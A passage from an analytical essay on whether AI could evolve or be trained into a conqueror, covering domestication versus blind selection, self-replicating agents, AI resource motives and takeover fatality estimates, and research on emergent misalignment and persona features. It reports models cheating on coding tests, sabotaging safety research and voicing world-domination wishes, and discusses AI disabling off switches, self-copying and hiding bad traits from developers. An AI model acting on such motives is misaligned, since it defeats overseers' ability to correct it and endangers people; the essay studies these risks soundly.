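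Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI qualifies fully, at least so far. GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself.

Suppose that developers find and remove 10% of the corner-cutting agents in each round. For every successor that an honest agent leaves, a corner-cutter now leaves 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945, so the trait slowly dies out. More generally, a trait with an advantage of *s* spreads only if (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1, where *d* is the share that developers remove. To stop a trait with a 5% advantage from spreading, they have to remove just under 5% of the systems with it in every round.

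Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is the accuracy of copying, which must be high enough to preserve useful traits but not so high that it leaves no variation to select from. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. A third is whether small changes tend to have small effects, which lets a population improve step by step. A fourth is whether only some parts of an organism reproduce, as in animals with separate sex cells.

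AI development differs from typical evolution in other ways. Most animals inherit genes from one or two parents, whereas AI companies take ideas from all their rivals, so the lines of descent mix. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process, and they think that choosing which variants survive matters more than choosing the changes. A farmer can leave mutation to chance and still control the crop by deciding which seeds to sow.

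They do not claim that domestication makes AI safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also do not think market competition has to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, the legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

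The airline comparison works best for harms that customers can see. A crash is obvious, but an agent that has become almost impossible to replace may look like a good product for years. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, and that engineers understand much less about how it works. Both facts make AI harder to regulate. They see no reason why either should cause people to select for selfishness. That is fair, but people can select for a trait without noticing it.

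### Digital parasites

The evolutionary warning appeared again in April 2026 in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. It is about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domestication and blind selection. They think AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

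One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a virtual computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how Ray set aside a block of memory, usually about 60,000 bytes, and put in a program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Its descendants competed for memory and processing time, and random errors occasionally changed their code. Ray did not choose which descendants survived.

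Parasites evolved that used other programs' code to copy themselves. Other programs then evolved immunity, and new parasites evolved that could get around it. Hyper-parasites evolved that used the parasites to reproduce and drove them to extinction. In the uniform communities that remained, programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and cheats later invaded those groups.

Blind selection can therefore produce exploitation from an ancestor that did not exploit others. Tierra is weaker evidence that selection would produce ambition, because Ray's parasites were short strings of instructions that had no picture of the world and made no plans. To produce something like Pizarro, selection would have to act on systems that already plan, for long enough to make survival or dominance one of their final goals.

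Ray also had to work to make evolution possible. Almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so he designed a language of 32 instructions that tolerated changes better. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) used another digital world, Avida, and searched three billion random sequences for any that could copy themselves. They found 170. Most of these could evolve but some could not, so self-copying does not guarantee evolution, even in a digital world made for it.

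Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-improving coding agents, as a step towards an ecosystem. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result by having it fix software bugs and solve coding challenges. The agents can become better at coding and so at modifying themselves. Boudry objects that people chose the tests. Since success on them largely determines which agents have successors, he regards the process as breeding.

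The Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) supports him. It reports that such systems improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends partly on how well people measure improvement. But researchers at the same laboratory have built a Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose tests get harder as the agent gets better. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), Alex Iacob, a member of the team, explains that a test defines progress as well as measuring it. If the test also evolves, people control the definition only indirectly. The machine is still far from Tierra, which had no test at all, but it weakens the argument that people always set the standard.

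### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with domestication is that people will select AI for intelligence. People control the animals and plants they breed because people are more intelligent, so a breeder who selects for a different coat, better milk or bigger corn remains in control. Selecting AI for intelligence could remove the advantage that this control depends on.

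Boudry responds with the example of chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. These programs now far surpass every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that a system can become extremely good at something without wanting to dominate anyone. They are poor evidence about an AI that runs a company, because nothing a chess program can do off the board would help it win. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that such a program has no information about what it is or how people trained it. They also report that many people expect companies to have strong incentives to build AI that understands its own situation.

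The two sides are partly discussing different things. Müller and colleagues worry that people will lose the ability to control AI, while Boudry answers that intelligence does not give AI a motive to escape control. Both could be right. For example, a breeder whose animals kept getting smarter might have no trouble for years, then be unable to contain the first one that had a reason to leave.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a system does something catastrophic in one in a million situations, testing it in ten thousand situations has about a 1% chance of revealing this, but using it a hundred million times would lead to about a hundred catastrophes.

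Boudry accepts that testing only outward behaviour is risky, but points out that breeders did this for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already noted that it sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. The potato comparison is only mildly reassuring, since a farmer can stop planting a bad variety and need not fear that it will behave well only during testing. The testing problem is a good reason for caution with any powerful AI, but it does not show that selection would give AI a drive to dominate, since a rare catastrophe could be a simple blunder.

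### Traits that breeders do not notice

Müller and colleagues also say that AI has no single breeder. Many developers publish their models for anyone to copy and modify, and a model that its developer selected for docility may pass to a platform that wants engagement or to criminals who want it to evade filters. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate choices of thousands of people, many of whom had no plan. He argues that such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will develop the same bad character. He adds that if criminals breed a dangerous AI, the harm still comes from human purposes.

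Boudry is right that selection does not become blind just because many people are doing it. But variety is less reassuring if one dangerous kind of AI could do great harm, because more developers means more chances to produce it. Developers can also favour the same trait without knowing it. If every company tends to keep the agent that is most troublesome to replace, then together they will favour agents that are hard to remove. Boudry himself complains that the pressure to make AI helpful has made it sycophantic, although few people would ask for a flatterer. Sycophancy is a long way from domination, however, and developers can train against it once they notice it.

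Farmers have even bred a kind of deception by accident. When they weeded barnyard grass out of rice fields, they pulled up the plants they recognised and the ones they missed went to seed. Over many generations, a form evolved that closely resembles young rice. In the numerical example, suppose that some of the corner-cutting agents are hard to detect, so developers catch only 1% of them instead of 10%. Each then leaves about 1.04 successors (1.05 × 0.99) for every one that an honest agent leaves, so the hidden corner-cutters spread while the obvious ones disappear.

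Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI which hid selfish motives to survive selection would already have to be selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. But selection can produce a misleading appearance without any motive to hide, as it did when it made barnyard grass look harmless to farmers. Boudry and Friederich add that a Darwinian version of this story needs many generations of AI, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever responding effectively. Unlike farmers dealing with barnyard grass, AI developers can retrain their models, and they regularly do so when they find bad behaviour. Boudry thinks that apparent deception in current models mostly imitates human stories, and expects retraining to keep working against it.

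### AI that copies itself

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people controlling how AI systems reproduce. They describe an AI that copied itself without supervision as feral, like a domestic animal that escapes and breeds on its own. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports tests in which AI agents copied themselves. Müller and colleagues cite this as a sign that an ecosystem may be close, but acknowledge that the ability did not evolve.

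Copying alone would not be enough for AI systems to evolve such drives. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, but most of them do not mutate, so selection has little variation to act on. An AI that can write code could supply that variation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to the way bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI might similarly work out what it needed to survive, then find the code and add it. Boudry and Friederich count such borrowing as a departure from typical Darwinian evolution. That departure could make the process more dangerous, because it would also make it much faster.

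They add that an intelligent AI might plan its own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind. That is true, but it would not be domestication either, because people would no longer control the selection. An AI that chose its successors by its own criteria could preserve decent values or remove them, depending on what it cared about.

Trying to remove feral AI could make the problem worse. Müller and colleagues compare this to the overuse of antibiotics, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, but expects a lasting arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who defend against them. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He thinks feral AI would threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved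 so quickly that nobody had time to respond.

His main exception is also the most relevant to the conquest analogy. Humans drove several species of large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, which Boudry attributes to the contest between an intelligent, technologically skilled species and much less intelligent ones. Parasites can also do terrible damage without wiping out their hosts, as the epidemics in Mexico did. Boudry answers that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI, which people could use to hunt it down. This would give people an advantage that the mammoths did not have, provided that the domesticated systems were loyal and nearly as capable as the feral ones.

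A reader of Boudry's essay supported his argument by comparing feral AI to feral dogs, which differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people bred to be tame and keep many of those animals' habits. Feral AI would likewise begin with the character its developers had given it. How long that character lasted would depend on how fast the systems changed and on whether behaving decently made them easier to catch.

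### Agreement on self-copying AI

Both sides accept that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, and that control over reproduction matters more than whether an AI reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose. Szathmáry and his co-authors want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

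Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how close the danger is and how much precaution it justifies. Müller and colleagues cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. This objection is weaker against a ban on releasing self-copying agents than against restrictions on AI as a whole, since few useful products need to spread across other people's computers without permission.

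Under such a ban, regulators would still have to decide how much self-modification to allow inside laboratories and companies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem will be hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as whether the model itself is capable or deceptive.

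## Whether an AI would want land, energy or anything else humans hold

An AI with a strong urge to expand, whether that urge came from selection or from some other goal, would not necessarily expand by taking what people have. Cortés and Pizarro wanted things that were in Mexico and Peru, whereas software can run wherever there are computers and power. Most of the matter and energy for building more computers is beyond Earth.

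The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed a type of neural network behind much of the speech recognition and translation of the 2010s, has argued for years that advanced AIs would have little interest in what humans hold. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he writes that space is suitable for properly designed robots and "offers many more resources than our thin film of biosphere". He expects some AIs to stay fascinated by life, at least until they fully understand it, but most to be more interested in what they can build in the asteroid belt and beyond. In a 2017 interview with BCG, a consulting firm, he said that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. He added that people are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them, and that the world's ants still weigh about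 as much as its people.

Schmidhuber accepts that an AI would want resources, so instrumental convergence alone does not refute his argument. But he also writes that humans "won't play a significant role" in spreading intelligence through the cosmos, and that this is fine, so he does not promise that people will stay in charge. People who have nothing against ants still pour concrete over their nests, so the comparison to ants is only partly reassuring.

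### What AI uses now

According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, data centres use electricity for servers, storage, network equipment, cooling, and the lights and office equipment of their staff. The agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, so data centres already use about 7% as much power as people's bodies do.

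By 2027, one server rack the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which a machine in space can shed only by radiation. Earth's air and water make cooling much easier, so space is less suitable for computers than Schmidhuber suggests.

Data centres already compete with people for land and water. *In a divided America, the left and right unite to oppose artificial intelligence data centers* (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026) quotes residents of Cass County, Nebraska, as saying that farmland typically costs $10,000 an acre and that developers sometimes offer at least four times that. At $40,000 an acre, a 1,300-acre site would cost $52 million, about 0.03% of the price of Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre complex planned in New Mexico. Developers on that scale can easily outbid a farmer. In New Mexico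 the dispute is about water, because the state's largest reservoir has fallen to 1.3% of its capacity. Oracle, which announced the project, says the complex's closed cooling system will use little water.

So far the buyers are companies, which have to pay for what they take and obey the authorities. Cass County has approved a 12-month moratorium on data centres, and New Mexico's supreme court has halted the use of a new well for Project Jupiter during a legal challenge. These disputes show that something with no use for crops can still need farmland, though they aren't evidence of what an AI would want. An AI also needs people, and if it lost all human cooperation today, it would soon stop running. Oracle expects Project Jupiter to provide 1,500 long-term jobs, and many more people make the chips and keep the power on.

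### Why indifference might be enough

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks an AI with no feelings about humanity would probably destroy us, because it could use the energy in living things. By his rough recollection, burning everything that grows on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day. The biosphere holds very little energy compared with the Sun, but an AI could collect both. A truly indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere if that yielded more energy than it took.

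An AI could also kill everyone without touching the biosphere. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. It might even want the Sun as raw material. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with its mass and energy.

Schmidhuber also expects AI to use the Sun. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he told a conference that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth and the rest escapes us, but "It's not going to stay like that". He and Soares therefore predict rather similar construction projects. AI's move into space would spare Earth only if the builders left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

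Perhaps most AIs would want only a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. A single AI that wanted much more could be enough to threaten what humans hold, unless other AIs restrained it.

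Trade might give an AI a reason to keep people alive, but the AI might gain more by taking what they have. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make the hot dogs and buns it wants, and Sylvania needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45. This shows that trading can be better than not trading, but not that it is better than conquest. If Freedonia could save five hours by seizing Sylvania's land, it would gain more than the one hour it saves by trading. Yudkowsky observes that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. Similarly, Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented,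 and that the remaining ones are around because some people like horses.

Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Schmidhuber's comparison with ants fails here, because no ant colony could do this. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching people closely enough to stop them. In the discussion below his essay, the researcher Carl Shulman answered that several superintelligent guards for every human would need little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. That would be a small amount for an AI with a solar system at its disposal, though perhaps not for one that had only just taken power.

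### One part in 2.2 billion

The cost of leaving Earth its sunlight is easy to work out. Earth's radius *r* is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. At that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², and Earth catches the part that falls on a disc with an area of π*r*². Its share is therefore

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

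or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's wealth would not save people unless it also wanted to save them. He compares relying on that wealth to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can afford it, but he won't pay for something he has no interest in. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are many more possible things to buy than that.

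In a reply to Soares's essay, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity. With so little at stake, even a slight preference for keeping people alive or getting rid of them would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would gladly spend far more than that on things like respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions.

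Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be right, since a rich AI would let people die if it had no concern for them but might not if it had a little. The dispute is about how likely that little concern is. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and he knows of no intelligent system that we could count on to be completely indifferent. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also suspects that an AI might care about something only roughly like humans and replace us with an improved version. People who decided to preserve nature might likewise redesign it so that wild animals don't suffer.

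How much an AI must care about humanity to save it also depends on how the AI values additional resources. Suppose it gains one point from every unit of sunlight it uses, where one unit is the amount that reaches Earth. While it has only Earth's sunlight, it gives up half a point by leaving people half. Once it has the whole Sun, it gives up a full point by leaving Earth its sunlight, even though it has 2.2 billion other units. If saving humanity is worth a tenth of a point to this AI, it will not do so in either case.

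Suppose instead that the AI gains one point each time its energy supply doubles. It would lose a point by leaving people half of Earth's sunlight, because that halves its supply, but less than a billionth of a point by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth. If it values sparing people at a tenth of a point, that is far too little to protect them while it is confined to Earth, but far more than enough once it has the Sun.

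Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research debated this with a reader of his essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt, like Christiano, thinks that a slight concern for people could be enough for an AI to spare them. The reader answered that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just eats peaches, rather than making apples 1% of his diet. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, the reader said, and an AI that liked people slightly might still prefer another galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up that billionth. He thinks this kind of concern is natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The reader thought this was a good description of humans but a bad one of AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system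 for succeeding at its tasks.

Even an AI that valued every star equally might spare people if it cared enough about each person. A commenter on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI that gains 1,000 points for each star it uses and loses one point for each person it kills. It would lose about eight billion points by killing everyone, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid that. The commenter put the chance that training would give an AI such preferences at only about 1%.

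### An AI that is still on Earth

Schmidhuber's argument applies to an AI that already has factories in space. To build the first of them, it would need metal, fuel and launch sites on Earth. Until they were running, nearly everything it could reach would be on Earth, so the figure of one part in 2.2 billion would not yet apply.

Earth could become unlivable even if the AI never took anything that people were using. Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible and more important danger than a Dyson sphere. A rough calculation supports him. If data centres' power use doubled 15 times from its 2025 level, it would equal about 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If that power came from a source that adds heat to the planet, such as nuclear fusion, the waste heat alone would warm Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At the IEA's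 projected rate of roughly one doubling in five years, this would take 75 years, but machines that built more machines might reach that level much sooner.

An AI that cared slightly about people could slow its growth on Earth until it had moved its industry elsewhere. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Because expansion through space could continue for billions of years, he thinks a patient AI would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually have. However, an AI that cared only very slightly might not protect much besides people's lives. Greenblatt points out that it could keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

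An AI would lose much more from the delay if it were competing with other AIs. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month, and they will divide space in proportion to the size of their industries. If one pauses for a month to protect people, the other's industry becomes twice as large, and the first AI's share of space falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of everything, compared with less than a billionth if it had no competitors. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Schmidhuber expects intense competition among AIs in space, which makes his argument less reassuring unless they could agree to leave Earth alone.

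Impatience could have a similar effect, because an AI that cared mostly about the near future would want to avoid even a month's delay. But Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make takeover less attractive and deals with people more attractive.

### Taking, disarming and ruling

Conquerors may want to take resources, remove a threat or rule people. Settlers in Australia wanted land, the East India Company's directors saw no way to be safe without subduing the whole country, and the Spaniards in Mexico wanted people to work for them. Schmidhuber's argument about space addresses only the first motive.

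An AI's interest in removing a threat would probably be strongest early on, while people could still switch it off or build a rival. The coffee robot has no use for asteroids, but it still has a reason to disable its off switch. Christiano expects this motive to be most dangerous in a weak AI, which might carry out threats to make people back down, or might not consider itself safe while people were alive. A stronger AI could instead confiscate computers and post guards. If it could also expand into space without a fight, war would be less tempting on Carlsmith's account, because the AI would have a better alternative.

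Greenblatt says a slight concern for people would do little to restrain an AI that was fighting for control, and he estimates the dangers from the takeover and from industrial expansion separately. If misaligned AI took over, he thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about an 80% chance that this would be enough to protect them from its industrial expansion, which gives a combined chance of roughly 70%. After allowing for AIs that care much more, or that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Deaths in the takeover itself, and the small chance that an AI would actively want people dead, raise the total chance of extinction to about 25%. He expects about half of all people to die on average. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the numbers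 are mainly useful for showing how he weighs the dangers against each other.

An AI would have a reason to rule people only if it valued ruling in itself, needed something from them, or wanted to keep them from interfering. At present it would need their work for almost everything. An AI that took power before robots could run chip factories and power stations would have to pay, deceive or force many people to keep working. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people might help it keep human allies during that time. Like the conquerors' need for labour, the AI's need for workers would protect people only until the AI could replace them.

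## What AI takes from human writing

Greenblatt's estimates rely on a misaligned AI having at least a small wish to keep people alive. Any such wish would probably come from the human writing used in pretraining.

Cortés and Moctezuma shared no books, teachers or prophets. A language model, by contrast, learns from what people have written about promises, mercy and the treatment of strangers, so its developers don't have to explain from scratch why murder is wrong. The results so far are fairly good. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger writes that most current models seem to him pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each want after long, well-informed reflection, he would probably pick Claude, though he thinks it would be close. Hubinger works at Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of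 its models. He is also very worried about future models.

Human moral ideas are a weaker safeguard than this suggests, because the conquistadors had them too. The men who took Cuzco had grown up with commandments against killing and stealing. Human writing also records ambition, cruelty and conquest, often admiringly. Any large collection of text is likely to include both Cortés's letters to the king and the arguments against conquest that theologians made at Valladolid. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting both, so the model learns to portray conquistadors as well as their critics. How it later treats people depends on which of these characters further training brings out.

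### From bad code to world domination

Marks and colleagues call their account of this process the persona selection model. In it, post-training selects and refines a character called the Assistant. The account predicts that when developers reward a reply to a request, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that reply, in everything it does, including unrelated tasks.

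The rule resembles the way a reader revises an opinion of somebody in a novel. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is conscientious and gives a 1% chance that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer accidentally leaves a security hole in one program out of 100, while a malicious one puts a hole in every second program. After one program with a hole, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

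0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%.

A second such program raises the chance to about 96%. If the user had asked for a hole, perhaps for a computer security class, both kinds of programmer would have supplied one, so the chance would stay at 1%. Marks and colleagues think real training only roughly resembles this calculation.

Experiments on emergent misalignment fit the rule well. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to advocate enslaving humans and give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. A model trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code.

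Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four openly available models. They trained copies of each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions, and trained other copies on good answers from the same fields. Then they asked every copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the replies. The copies trained on harmful answers gave coherent but misaligned replies between 17% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject, compared with less than 0.5% for the other copies. Training on a few thousand harmful answers in one field therefore led to misaligned replies to questions well outside it.

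Anthropic found something similar in coding environments it uses for real training. Amodei writes that researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Claude learned to cheat. According to Marks and colleagues, it also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. The researchers fixed this by asking Claude to cheat whenever it could, so that cheating no longer implied bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play.

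The cheating experiment weakens the first of the optimists' three differences. Nobody rewarded Claude for wanting to rule the world, and ruling the world is such a roundabout way to pass a coding test that instrumental reasoning is a poor explanation too. The persona selection model offers a simpler explanation, which is that in human writing, people who cheat are more likely to have other bad traits. Although evolution did not shape Claude, it shaped the people whose writing Claude learned from, and that writing is full of their appetite for power. An AI could therefore pick up something like a conqueror's drive from human writing.

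A stated desire is weaker evidence than an attempt to act on it, and a model that talks like a film villain might not act like one if it had real power. The sabotage is harder to dismiss because the model also did something harmful.

### Villains inside the network

Researchers have also looked for these characters inside the models. They use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as sarcasm or a request to break the rules. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's behaviour changes.

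In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o before and after it became misaligned. They found several features that correspond to misaligned characters, including one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the bad training seems to have activated something the model had already learned. A small amount of further training on harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment.

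Vetter and colleagues did this with their four models. Strengthening a single feature in one model made 62% of its replies misaligned, far more than the harmful training had. Strengthening a feature in another produced declarations such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Most of the features that caused misalignment related to pursuing power and control and treating ethical limits as obstacles. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the results.

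They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most strongly, and found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn about villains from human writing. But models trained on the documents themselves did not reliably become misaligned. Models did become misaligned when they were trained on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content.

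This negative result is reassuring about human writing, because it suggests that a model can train on stories about tyrants without becoming tyrannical. It also fits the persona selection model, since a story about a tyrant gives little evidence about the Assistant compared with an answer in the Assistant's own voice. However, Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written wording made the difference, and they used a million documents as a stand-in for the models' actual pretraining data, which they did not have.

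Other evidence concerns the Assistant's ordinary character. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Lu and colleagues found a direction of activity in several models that represents being an assistant, with helpful human professionals close to the Assistant's end. This direction exists before post-training, which suggests that developers picked out an existing type of character.

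Not every misaligned model has a consistent villain's personality. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model separately on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. People can show the same mismatch, and many conquerors thought well of themselves, but the finding makes it risky to infer an AI's character from what it says about itself.

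Bad training might also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and stable, which would be a different problem from choosing the wrong character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes distinguishing the two by training a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep portraying all its other characters as before. If the Assistant still turned nasty, its character would have changed without a general collapse in the model's ability to portray characters.

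### Whether stories about dangerous AI make it dangerous

Once a model represents the Assistant as an AI, it can draw on everything people have written about AI, much of which is about machines that turn on their makers. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

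If models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, warnings about AI takeover could make takeover more likely. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words) each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with almost all discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

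They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The misaligned option usually offered something instrumentally useful, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often each model chose it before post-training. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not like those in the second.

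| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The result in the last row is the most impressive, because the good documents helped almost as much in situations they did not cover. The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so 51% may reflect confusion more than a preference for misaligned options, and the extra bad stories made no difference in the other scenarios. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable writing as well as the frightening stories.

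After post-training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Other ways of adding these stories did cause lasting harm, so the order and timing of the training seem to matter.

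These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from making choices with real consequences. Within those limits, the results give people little reason to stop writing about AI risk. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining still gave most of the benefit.

### Many motives instead of one

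Amodei uses this picture of AI to criticise the classic argument for takeover. As he describes it, an AI trained on a huge variety of tasks learns to seek power everywhere because power is useful for most of them. He objects that the argument presents a vague idea about incentives as a proof, and that it assumes an AI pursues a single narrow goal in a coldly calculating way. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models are psychologically complex and inherit a vast range of humanlike motives from pretraining. Post-training mostly selects among these motives, but it can also teach a model how to go about a task, so that the model does not have to work out its methods purely from the result it wants.

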